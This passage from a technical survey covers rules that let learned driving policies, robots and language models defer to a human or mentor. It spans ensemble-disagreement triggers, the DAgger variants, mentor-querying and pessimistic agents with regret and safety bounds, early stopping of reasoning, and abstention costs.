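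An early deferral rule for learned driving used a predictor instead of an ensemble. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a second network to predict whether the driving network's steering would differ from the demonstrator's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. About 22% of the training examples exceeded this threshold. When the second network predicted a difference this large, the demonstrator, a program in a racing simulator, took over. On three test tracks, a policy trained only to copy the demonstrator drove perfectly with this help. The demonstrator was in control 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic.

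The method is called SafeDAgger, after DAgger, a training procedure in which the learner drives, the demonstrator supplies the right action for every situation the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on the enlarged data. DAgger could require up to 390,000 of these labels per round, whereas SafeDAgger used at most 30,000 because the demonstrator labelled only situations that the predictor flagged. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without help.

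But the predictor is also a trained network, so on ice its output is as much an extrapolation as the steering. Zhang and Cho's error measure also did not include the brake, so a car that steered correctly into an icy bend without slowing down would have had an error of zero.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced the predictor with the spread of an ensemble's actions. Their earlier *DropoutDAgger* (2017) obtained the spread from a single network by randomly switching off parts of it. During training, the demonstrator proposes an action at every step, and the ensemble may act only if its variance is at most χ and the squared distance between its mean and the demonstrator's action is at most τ. After training, there is usually no demonstrator's action to compare with, so the rule can use only the variance test.

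Menda and colleagues tested the two conditions separately on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks. They first set the thresholds so that each condition let the ensemble act in the same share of states. Under the spread condition, these states were close to the demonstrations, while under the deviation condition they included scattered states where the ensemble matched the demonstrator by chance. In another test, with fixed thresholds and 30 repetitions, there were no failures under the spread condition in any of the six training rounds, but there were some under each of the two settings of the deviation condition. The spread condition also gave the better trade-off for a simulated running robot with five networks.

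Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats familiar situations as safe. This assumption fails in bottlenecks, where even the demonstrator has to pass close to danger. For example, a narrow gap between parked cars may appear in hundreds of demonstrations and still leave little room for error.

### Fewer switches and a budget for help

With a single threshold, control may pass back and forth many times when the predicted error hovers around the threshold. Each switch takes time, because the human has to drop other work and understand the situation. Suppose one switch takes as long as L actions, and each intervention needs a switch to the human and a switch back. Helping ten times for two actions each then takes as long as 20L + 20 actions, while helping twice for ten actions each takes as long as 4L + 20.

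*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore used two thresholds. The human takes over when SafeDAgger's predicted error exceeds the higher threshold. The robot resumes only when its proposed action differs from the human's actual action by less than the lower threshold. In three simulated movement tasks, this reduced switching between human and robot control by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger.

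The LazyDAgger paper also reports a test on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth. LazyDAgger succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with 21 switches in total, and SafeDAgger in 2 of 10 with 53. The human performed more actions under LazyDAgger, 43 compared with 34. In both LazyDAgger failures, the robot never handed control to the human even though its action was far from the human's, so longer interventions could not have helped.

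The same group addressed bottlenecks in a later method, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021). It trains each ensemble member on a different random sample of the demonstrations and combines the ensemble's spread with a learned estimate of the risk of failing the task, a kind of estimate the next section discusses. The designer chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that the same percentage of the states the robot has already visited exceed it.

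The robot had to thread a ring over a peg in a simulator, and its training started with 30 demonstrations. In the table, success without help, measured over 100 trials, shows how good a policy each rule's interventions produced. Success with help, measured over 20 trials, shows how well the rule worked for deferral.

| Trigger | Success without help | Success with help | Handovers per successful trial |
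|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 85% | 4.00 |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 55% | 1.73 |
| Ensemble spread only | 49% | 90% | 1.39 |
| Predicted risk only | 49% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Spread or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 73% | 100% | 1.35 |

The spread of the ensemble's outputs alone detected most of the problems. The risk estimate also detects states that may be familiar but are hard to get out of, such as a ring wedged against the peg.

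A 1% budget can leave the human in control for much more than 1% of steps. Spread and risk each have their own 1% budget, and together they triggered a switch at 1.94% of steps. After a switch, the human kept control for a while, and performed about a fifth of all actions in the successful trials with help. The budget also applies only to states like those the robot has already visited. On ice, the spread might exceed a threshold set on dry roads at every step.

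### Recent experiments with robots

Many current robots use vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training several from scratch would be too expensive. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned one pretrained model twice, shuffling the data differently each time. Both resulting models turn random noise into a movement in small steps, and the uncertainty score measures how far the directions they predict at these steps differ.

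They set the alarm threshold using only successful runs, 20 per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. It was 64% for pushing a T-shaped block, 79% for simulated household tasks with altered scenes, and 73% for a real arm that handled bowls and Lego bricks among unfamiliar objects. The average was 72%. The ensemble raised false alarms in 19% of successful runs, which, given the 72% average, implies that it caught about 63% of failures.

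Using four members instead of two raised accuracy on the real robot from 73% to 78%, but each decision took 2.5 times as long as with a single policy, up from 1.5 times with two. Nobody took over when an alarm went off, so the experiment doesn't show how many failures a handover would have prevented.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tested handovers in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, but only before the robot started moving. They used Römer and colleagues' score, computed from a two-member ensemble, to rank 500 starting situations from ten household tasks by uncertainty. A policy trained on more demonstrations then took over the most uncertain ones. This stronger policy succeeded about 80% of the time. The original policy succeeded 24% of the time at first and about 50% after further training. To keep overall success within two percentage points of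 the stronger policy's, the ensemble had to hand over 79% of cases on average.

The ensemble achieved 48% of the improvement over random handover that perfect hindsight would have allowed. Counting the demonstrations for each task achieved 52%. Within a single task, after further training, the ensemble achieved only 7%. Luck explains part of this poor result, since 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same start. When Keller and colleagues added disturbances, such as a blacked-out camera or a reworded instruction, and trained the stronger policy to cope with them, the figure within tasks rose to 40%, and handing over 27% of cases was enough. The ensemble was evidently good at detecting that the demonstrations barely covered a task, but much worse at identifying the harder starts within a familiar task.

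Disagreement between policies is different from the randomness of a single policy. One baseline for detecting failures in *SAFE* (2025) is the variance among several actions sampled from one policy. At a yellow light, this variance is high even if every member of an ensemble has learned that the demonstrator brakes 90% of the time. In Keller and colleagues' comparison, the best of three scores based on one policy's own randomness achieved 29% of the possible improvement, and the other two did worse than random handover.

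Other signals from a single network look more promising. Keller and colleagues measured how far a situation lies from the demonstrations in the network's internal representation. This measure performed as well as the ensemble and was up to 50 times faster. Rao, Zhao and colleagues derived a signal from the steps by which one network generates an action in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026). The signal identified failing runs well before they ended, and did so at least as accurately as methods that need repeated sampling or extra training. *ARMADA* (2025) uses a policy's internal representation to decide when to call a human, so that one person can supervise several robots.

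An alarm must also come early enough for the baseline to act. *LM-X* (2026) measured warning times on seven real robot tasks, with the alarm set to go off in 10% of successful runs. The alarm came an average of 0.93 seconds before failure, or 1.54 seconds when the model had broader pretraining. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 26 metres in 1.54 seconds, which is enough distance to brake to a stop on dry asphalt but not on ice.

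### Why agreement among a few networks proves less

When every policy in the version space agrees, the demonstrator would agree too, because realizability means the demonstrator's policy is in that space. Five trained networks can agree on ice and all differ from the demonstrator, because none of them has to be close to the demonstrator's policy there. SeqRejectron also uses few validators, but it selects them for how early they disagree on recordings from the test environment.

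Training doesn't sample evenly from the policies that fit the data. Suppose only one training run in ten produces a network that slows down on ice. Five independent runs then have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of producing no such network. For a 95% chance of at least one, the designer needs 29 members, or 299 if only one run in a hundred produces one. The unanimity rule would defer because such a policy exists in the class and fits the data, however rarely training produces it.

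In a large ensemble, the standard deviation can also stay low when one member's output differs sharply from the rest. If one member out of five outputs 20 km/h and the others 50, the standard deviation is 12 km/h and the car defers. If it is one member out of a hundred, the standard deviation is only 3 km/h, below the threshold of 5. Using the difference between the highest and lowest speeds would avoid this, but then a single badly trained member could keep triggering handovers.

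Theory gives further reasons for caution. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that averaging networks retrained on the same data reduces the variation caused by the training procedure, which is separate from the variation that different training data would cause. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) analyses a simplified model of very large networks, in which an infinite ensemble is equivalent to one infinitely wide network and the spread among members differs from the conventional measure of uncertainty.

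Suppose the five members approach an icy bend and output 50, 49, 51, 50 and 50 km/h. The spread is 0.6 km/h, less than on the dry bend, so the car doesn't defer and takes the bend at 50 km/h, where the demonstrator would have slowed to 25. The members agree because they all learned from dry roads, where a shiny surface never mattered.

Language models provide real examples of shared errors, because researchers can check their answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families agreed on an answer marked as wrong for 6 of 198 difficult science questions. Two of these answers were right but in an unexpected format. In one of the real errors, about enthalpy of formation, the models shared the convention of giving the value per mole. The panel was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems.

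The rule for using disagreement can greatly change how many errors an ensemble lets through. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on questions about Colombian law and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so all fifteen can have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. A rule that deferred at any disagreement would therefore have let through far fewer errors than the vote, though it might also have deferred on a large share of the questions.

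### More diverse members and better thresholds

One response is to make the members more different, but changing only the random seed seems to achieve little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines two language models trained from the same base, with different seeds, to judge answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge increased the ensemble's effective size by only 0.11 independent judges. Mixing model families did not reliably make errors independent either.

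Training members on different random samples of the demonstrations, as ThriftyDAgger does, helps when relevant data are rare but not absent. If each sample is as large as the original set and drawn with replacement, it omits any given demonstration about 37% of the time. Suppose exactly one demonstration is on ice. With five members, there is an 89% chance that some were trained on it and others weren't, which can make their outputs on ice differ. If no demonstrations are on ice, resampling doesn't create this difference in training.

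Varying the input instead of the network can lower a policy's success rate. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) gave one robot policy several wordings of the same instruction and used the most central of the proposed actions. The policy's success rate fell by 16.8 percentage points to 68.8%. Errors specific to one wording partly cancelled out, but no method of combining the actions removed the bias that the rewordings shared.

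Letting ensemble members influence one another doesn't help either, because it can remove disagreement that could have triggered a deferral. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), language models debated questions on which they had initially disagreed. They had reached a unanimous wrong answer in 14.2% of these cases after one round and in 23.9% after three.

The other response is to calibrate the threshold on held-out data. When the models in the same study were unanimously wrong, conformal prediction (a calibration method explained in a later section) still flagged 81.9% of cases for human review, at a nominal error rate of 5%. A calibrated rule can therefore catch errors that a count of votes misses. The share flagged was highest in law, at 97.5%, but there the method tended to leave several answers open even when the models agreed, so it probably flagged many correct answers too.

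*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines a useful check for designers with labelled data. Average wrong agreement is the share of comparisons between pairs of ensemble members in which both give the same wrong answer. A low value on dry roads would be reassuring only about dry roads, and the check can't be run on the dashcam footage from winter roads because that footage doesn't record what the driver did and so has no labels.

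Römer and colleagues' calibration on successful runs has a similar limit. It controls false alarms in conditions like those of the calibration runs, but not the share of failures missed. In the icy bend example, all five members choose about 50 km/h, with a spread of 0.6 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h on the dry bend. Any threshold low enough to stop the car on the ice would also stop it on the dry road.

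## Deferring in unfamiliar situations or when predicted value is low

A car can also defer when its situation is far from every demonstrated one, or when it predicts that the rest of the drive will go badly. Neither trigger relies on comparing imitators, so either could catch a mistake that every member of an ensemble shares.

### Asking a mentor when nothing similar has come up

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that must avoid catastrophe while it learns. At each of T steps, the learner sees a situation s and either acts or asks a mentor, whose action it then observes. The mentor follows a fixed policy π* and is both the demonstrator and the baseline. The payoff μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs over all T steps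 is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the learner's, on the same situations.

Plaut and colleagues want total regret to tend to zero as the number of steps, T, grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T. This is much stricter than the usual goal, which is for average regret per step to tend to zero. A car that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has an error rate of 0.1%, but if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a crash, its chance of avoiding a crash is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The learner never observes the payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't learn how likely a crash was.

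To judge a situation it has never asked about, the learner relies on an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(s, π*(s)) − μ(s, π*(s′))| ≤ κ·‖s − s′‖.

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation s′ is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If κ is 0.01 per metre and the mentor braked 50 metres from an obstacle, then braking at 52 metres changes the chance of survival by at most 2 percentage points compared with what the mentor would do at that distance.

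The algorithm keeps a weight on each policy in a finite approximation of Π. At each step it works like this:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights. In either case, a policy now proposes an action.
3. Find the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action.
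4. If it is farther away than a set distance, ask the mentor and record the answer. If not, take the proposed action.

A familiar road is not enough to pass this test, because the mentor must have taken the proposed action somewhere nearby.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits the regret from each one. Let n be the number of features that describe a situation. With the distance set to T^(−2/(2n+1)), the number of mistakes grows like T^(1/(2n+1)), but each adds at most κ·T^(−2/(2n+1)) to the regret. Up to constants and logarithms, the total regret is therefore at most T^(−1/(2n+1)), and Plaut and colleagues bound the number of questions by T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

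These rates are encouraging only when the number of features, n, is small. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a learner with one feature has a regret of 1% over a million steps and asks a question at 10% of them. With ten features, its regret is 52% and it asks at 72% of steps. Halving that 72% would require a run about 4.4 trillion times as long.

### Why similarity alone is not enough

Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. If κ is 1, the wrong action can have a risk of up to 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section under local generalization, and 1 in 40,000 on average. A learner that asks the mentor 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections.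 It makes about 450,000 mistakes and survives with a probability of roughly 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, regret tends to 1 for every algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T.

They avoid this by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class Π that is simple enough to learn. Either Π has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner, or it has a finite VC dimension and the situations vary enough at random. Braking thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, since an opponent can always pick another distance inside the remaining gap. Random variation in the distances stops the opponent from choosing them that precisely.

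A simple class isn't enough either. Without local generalization, the payoff could be 1 for the mentor's action and 0 for every other, so a single mistake would be fatal. The learner would then have to be as reliable as one that "knows what it knows", and Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible in general without constantly asking the mentor questions, even when the class has a finite VC dimension and situations vary randomly.

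### Moves that cannot be undone

In this model the learner faces the same situations as the mentor, but a real car's actions determine where it goes next, and some mistakes can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a reward of 0, and the choice can't be reversed. A learner that can only try things out can't tell which action is the good one before committing to one of them.

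Some earlier work compares the learner with a reference policy that starts from the learner's current state. A learner in Hell scores perfectly by that measure, because no action it could take there would change its reward. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards.

They apply local generalization to what happens next. If the learner copies the mentor's action from a similar situation, the distribution of the next situation may change, in total variation, by at most κ times the distance between the two situations. The total regret in reward is then at most about T times the regret in the survival model. Roughly, the survival regret limits the chance that a mistake takes the learner somewhere the mentor would not have gone, and being there reduces reward by at most 1 per step.

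With a slightly improved algorithm, the survival regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). Both the regret in reward and the number of questions therefore grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so their averages per step tend to zero. With ten features (n = 10), halving the share of steps with a question takes a run about four million times as long. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as only barely sublinear when n is large. Since the learner begins with no data, it needs many questions to cover the whole space, and they expect initial demonstrations to help considerably.

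If the learner cannot ask for help, it has to find out for itself how far its skills extend. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes joint work with Liaw in which abstaining always earns 0 and acting may earn a large negative reward. They assume that acting is beneficial in fully familiar situations and that the reward changes only gradually with the distance between situations. The learner acts in regions near familiar situations until the evidence shows a loss, and always abstains beyond a certain distance. If situations are drawn independently from one distribution, its average regret tends to zero, but only because it accepts small losses while exploring.

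### Planning for the worst plausible world

Distance measures only how new a situation is, but an agent that predicts rewards can also consider what is at stake. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an agent that keeps a posterior over models of the world, whereas the Bayesian imitator described earlier kept one over models of the demonstrator. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

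Suppose model A has a posterior weight of 0.90 and assigns a value of 0.9 to taking an icy bend at full speed. Model B has a weight of 0.08 and predicts a crash, with a value of 0. Both assign slow driving a value of 0.7. An agent that maximizes expected reward takes the bend at full speed, since model A alone contributes 0.81 to the expected value. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers both models and slows down. With β = 0.85, it considers only model A and drives at full speed.

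To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one mentor model from its posteriors and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers whenever its pessimistic value is zero, because every policy might then lead to disaster.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same point, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. They assume that the true world and the mentor's policy belong to the model classes and that real rewards stay above some positive minimum. Both results are asymptotic, with no convergence rate.

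Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might. Here w is the prior weight of the true world model, and c compares it with the prior weight of a variant that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As in the argument against KL penalties, data from before E can't lower the variant's relative weight. If β is close enough to 1, the agent must take the variant seriously, and any policy that causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero.

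The designer doesn't need to know what E is, but a program must be able to recognize it from the history and the proposed action, within the computing limits that define the model class. The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, 99% confidence requires 1 − β to be 10⁻¹¹. As with the Bayesian imitator, letting the mentor act for a while first would raise w.

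The agent is cautious, but it can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. For any β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from ordinary expected value. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent used to high rewards has little to gain from a novel plan and a lot to lose. Whenever its best expected value is −1 or lower, it defers to a mentor for that step.

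Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving a reward of −L at every step from now on. All other outcomes are worth at most 1, so its best expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)·p. With L = 1,000, the agent defers as soon as p reaches 0.2%.

This probability comes from a prior over all computable environments that favours short programs. If a program of K bits can recognize the event E, a variant of the normal environment that gives −L from E onwards has at least about 2^(−K) times the normal environment's weight. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K+C), for some constant C, the agent's own optimizing policy never triggers E before a mentor does. The agent therefore never causes a particular catastrophe if the mentors never cause it.

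Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that this requires. A catastrophe that takes 1,000 bits to recognize in a car's sensor data would need an L of about 10³⁰¹, even without the constant. Meanwhile, the bound on the expected number of these safety deferrals is

L·ln(1/w)/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor for future rewards and w is again the prior weight of the true environment. It is finite over an endless lifetime, but for L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−100) it is already 6.9 million. A designer who raises L to cover more complicated catastrophes also weakens the guarantee that the agent will seldom defer.

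The agent also sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor, so that it can learn from strategies it would not have tried. At step t, it does this with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor keeps control for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. The mentors' share of the steps tends slowly to zero. With γ = 0.99, they are in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth.

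In return, Ebtekar and Cohen can prove a rate, which Cohen and Hutter could not. In all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent's expected future reward is close to or above the best mentor's, provided that the agent consults that mentor often enough. The theorem assumes that the prior includes the true environment and that real rewards are never negative. Because it compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current position, a car that has crashed could match a mentor in the same wrecked car, and only the safety theorem guards against the crash itself.

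### When the predictor is only approximate

No computer can calculate the expected values that Golden Handcuffs requires, so a real system would have to use a learned predictor. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (October 2026), Suwandi analyzes when such a system would still defer at the right moments, using a simplified version with a fixed number of steps.

Let F be the ideal best expected value and θ the threshold, so that the ideal agent defers when F ≤ θ. Suppose that, for every policy under consideration, the learned and ideal predictors differ by at most b in the probability they give to any outcome. Suppose also that the planner comes within ζ of the best value under the learned predictor. The learned rule then makes the same decision as the ideal one whenever

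|F − θ| > (L + 1)·b + ζ.

Closer to the threshold, the two may differ. To avoid missing any deferral the ideal rule would make, a designer can raise the threshold for the learned value to θ + (L + 1)·b. This conservative rule also defers in some cases where the ideal rule would not.

With L = 1,000 and θ = −1, an error b of 0.05% raises the threshold to about −0.5. An error of 0.2% raises it to 1, the highest possible value, so the agent defers at every step.

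Suwandi also shows that a small b is hard to certify. If the planner's policy reaches no situation more than c times as often as the policy that generated the training data, then b is at most √(c·η·ln 2/2), where η is the KL divergence, in bits, between the ideal and learned predictors over a whole training episode. Even with c = 1, certifying b = 0.05% requires η to be less than a millionth of a bit.

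The certificate also weakens after unusual events. If only one training episode in 10,000 contains the car's history so far, η for the rest of the drive may be 10,000 times as large and the bound on b 100 times as large. The certificate gives no bound for a history that never occurs in training, such as a first drive on an icy road.

A learned planner and an ideal planner can always agree on when to defer and still get different outcomes. Suppose a car comes to a fork leading to two bridges, one of which is down, and each is equally likely to be the one. Taking the sound bridge has a value of 1 and taking the other a value of 0. Both choices are worth 0.5 to the ideal planner, which breaks ties by going left. The learned predictor slightly overestimates the chance that the right-hand bridge is sound, so the learned planner goes right. With a deferral threshold of 0, neither planner defers.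 If the right-hand bridge is down, the learned planner fails and the ideal planner succeeds, however small the prediction error.

Suwandi's example depends on luck, because the ideal planner would have failed if the left-hand bridge had been down, and the two planners are equally safe on average. But it does show that matching deferrals is not enough to carry over a guarantee about a particular catastrophe. A designer also needs some control over the agent's actions between deferrals.

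### Stopping a language model midway

Low predicted value is easier to use when a single number measures success. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that write long chains of reasoning. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping early earns a fixed reward r between them, which represents the worth of handing the question to a person or a stronger model. The value of an unfinished text is then the probability that its final answer will be correct. The model stops when this probability first falls below r.

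If the probabilities are exact, this rule does at least as well on average as never stopping, and as deciding from the question alone. But it can do worse than waiting. Suppose r is 0.5 and the current probability of success is 0.4, but after the next few lines it will be either 0.9 or 0.1. The chance that it rises to 0.9 must be 37.5% for the average to be 0.4. Stopping now earns 0.5, whereas writing those lines and stopping only if the probability falls to 0.1 earns 0.65 on average.

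Davidov and colleagues account for this by subtracting a "recovery surplus" from their guarantee. They also prove that the rule is optimal when the underlying model is optimal, but this adds little. An optimal model's chance of success never changes midway through writing a text, because the only randomness is the model's own choice of words. In a car, the chance of success can recover for outside reasons, such as the road drying, but waiting to see may mean driving further onto the ice.

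A small network estimates the probability of success from the model's internal state at each token. It was trained on finished answers marked right or wrong, and the method was tested with two small open models on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench). The table compares answers on the competition problems when each method declined 90% of them.

| Model | Accuracy without stopping | Best rule with a fixed decision point | Stopping at any point |
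|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

On the school problems, where both models scored nearly 90%, declining a tenth of the questions raised accuracy to 92%. An estimator trained on one set of problems also worked well on the other, although both sets contained mathematics problems. In a test on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the rule removed all toxic responses by declining 30% of prompts, while the best alternative had to decline 60% to do the same.

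A cruder approach is to tell a model when to stop. Plaut reports a test of twelve language models as agents on 144 simulated tasks with software tools. The models were instructed to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The test had no control prompt with a general reminder to be careful and no mention of quitting, so such a reminder might have worked just as well.

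### Black ice and fallen blossom

Black ice is far more dangerous than the wet road it resembles. A road covered in pink blossom could be perfectly safe to drive on, even though it looks like nothing in the car's records.

If the car measures the distance between situations by comparing camera images, a bend with black ice is close to a wet bend that the mentor took at 50 km/h, so the car takes the icy bend at 50 km/h too. Local generalization fails when the road is described this way. Adding the road's temperature to the description could put the two situations far enough apart for the car to defer. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case in medicine. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots larger than 3 mm on an X-ray, a good encoding would have to treat spots of 3 and 3.1 mm as dissimilar. Their algorithm needs only the resulting distances, but these must be exactly right.

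Deferring in unfamiliar situations can go wrong, as a test in the video game CoinRun shows. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. According to Plaut, using an ensemble or a standard detector of unfamiliar inputs to decide when to hand over to a mentor did no better than handing over on randomly chosen levels. One of the best rules was to ask for help with a fixed probability at every step. It worked because an agent still playing after a long time had probably missed the coin, and missing it did no harm before help arrived.

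The pessimistic agents can respond to black ice only if something in their history marks it. If the thermometer drops below zero for the first time, a short program can pick out that moment, and a model that predicts disaster from then on still fits all the data. With enough pessimism, or a large enough L, the agent defers to the mentor. If the sensors record nothing unusual, no program can pick out the moment, and the safety theorems don't apply. A learned estimate of success may also miss the danger. In Davidov and colleagues' test, 36% of Phi-3's answers were wrong even on the tenth of competition problems it still answered.

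When the car meets blossom on the road, a learned value estimate might stay high and let it drive on, though nothing guarantees this. The distance rule makes the car ask a mentor, but one answer then covers similar roads. Under the rule from Plaut's work with Liaw, which has no mentor, the car abstains if the blossom is farther from familiar inputs than a set radius, even if it is harmless.

Golden Handcuffs can require far more precedents. If L is a million times larger than the theorem needs for "drives onto blossom", the agent's own policy can't drive onto blossom until that has already happened about 6,300 times. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad, which could also keep it from achieving anything its mentors can't. Even reaching a particular time step can count as novel. The number 2²⁰ has a short description, so with a large enough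 L the agent defers to a mentor at step 2²⁰ (1,048,576), whatever the road looks like.

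## Using outcome data to decide when the baseline should act

Driving records that include the result of each choice can show what demonstrations alone can't, such as that fallen blossom is harmless or that the demonstrator brakes too late on wet roads. With these records, the goal changes from matching the demonstrator to beating the baseline, and the learner can test whether departing from the baseline improves results.

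Suppose each record contains a situation, the driver's action (keep speed or slow down) and an outcome between 0 (a crash) and 1 (a safe and prompt passage). The outcome of the other action is unknown, so to estimate a policy's value, the learner uses only the records in which the driver did what the policy would have done, and divides each outcome by the probability that the driver would choose that action. If drivers slow down 80% of the time in some situation, a record of slowing down counts 1.25 times and a record of keeping speed counts five times.

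This calculation, called inverse propensity weighting, needs every action to have at least some positive probability κ in every situation. If drivers always slow down on ice, no weighting can recover what happens at full speed. Weighting also fails if something missing from the records affects both action and outcome. For example, drivers may slow down mainly when they feel the tyres slip. Drives where they slow down then end in more crashes, and without data on the slipping, the learner may wrongly estimate that slowing down is dangerous. However, the learner doesn't need realizability, because it is judged against the best policy in Π, whether or not that policy resembles any demonstrator.

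### Abstaining at a known price

The classic rule of this kind, which goes back to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, assigns a loss of 1 to a mistake and a loss of c to an abstention. An answer that is right with probability q has an expected loss of 1 − q, so the rule is to abstain when 1 − q exceeds c. With c = 0.05, a car drives on if it estimates a 97% probability that the object ahead is a plastic bag, and defers if it estimates only 90%.

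Penalties can also reflect how serious each mistake is. Suppose the penalty is 1 for hitting a stone and 0.02 for braking needlessly for a bag. For the car that is 90% sure it sees a bag, the expected penalty is then 0.10 for driving on, 0.05 for deferring and 0.018 for braking, so the car should brake even though the object is probably a bag.

Real systems have to learn these probabilities, and a network's stated confidence can be wrong. One alternative is to train a deferral function as well as a predictor. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, proves bounds for this approach. Minimising the combined cost of mistakes and abstentions directly is computationally intractable for most classes, so training minimises a smoother substitute. With the common logistic loss as the substitute, a result within t of the smallest possible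 loss has a true cost within

√(2(2 − c)·t)

of the smallest possible cost, provided that the class contains the best predictor. Otherwise the bound gains a term that more data doesn't remove.

With m labelled examples, t typically shrinks like 1/√m, so the bound on the true cost shrinks only like m^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as much data. A substitute based on the mean absolute error needs only four times as much, but its bound is (A + 1)·t for A possible answers. With a hundred answers, the bound is 101t, which is too loose to justify the faster rate.

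Mao tested three training methods on standard image datasets. Two trained the predictor and the deferral function together, using different surrogate losses, and the third trained the predictor first. The table gives the average loss per image, counting both mistakes and abstentions.

| Images | Price of abstaining | Together, logistic loss | Together, generalised cross-entropy | Predictor first |
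|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.48% | 3.62% | 3.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15% | 10.40% | 14.99% | 9.54% |
| SVHN | 3% | 1.61% | 2.16% | 0.93% |

Abstaining on every image would give a loss equal to the penalty in the second column, so the 14.99% for CIFAR-100 suggests that this method abstained almost every time. Training the predictor first did best on all three datasets, which is convenient for anyone who already has an expensive trained model.

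With several experts, each has its own cost, such as 1 when it is wrong plus a fee for using it. If these costs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Mao's bound for E experts has a leading factor of E + 1. Going from one expert to three doubles this factor. With the logistic loss, offsetting that increase takes 16 times as much data, even if nothing else in the bound grows.

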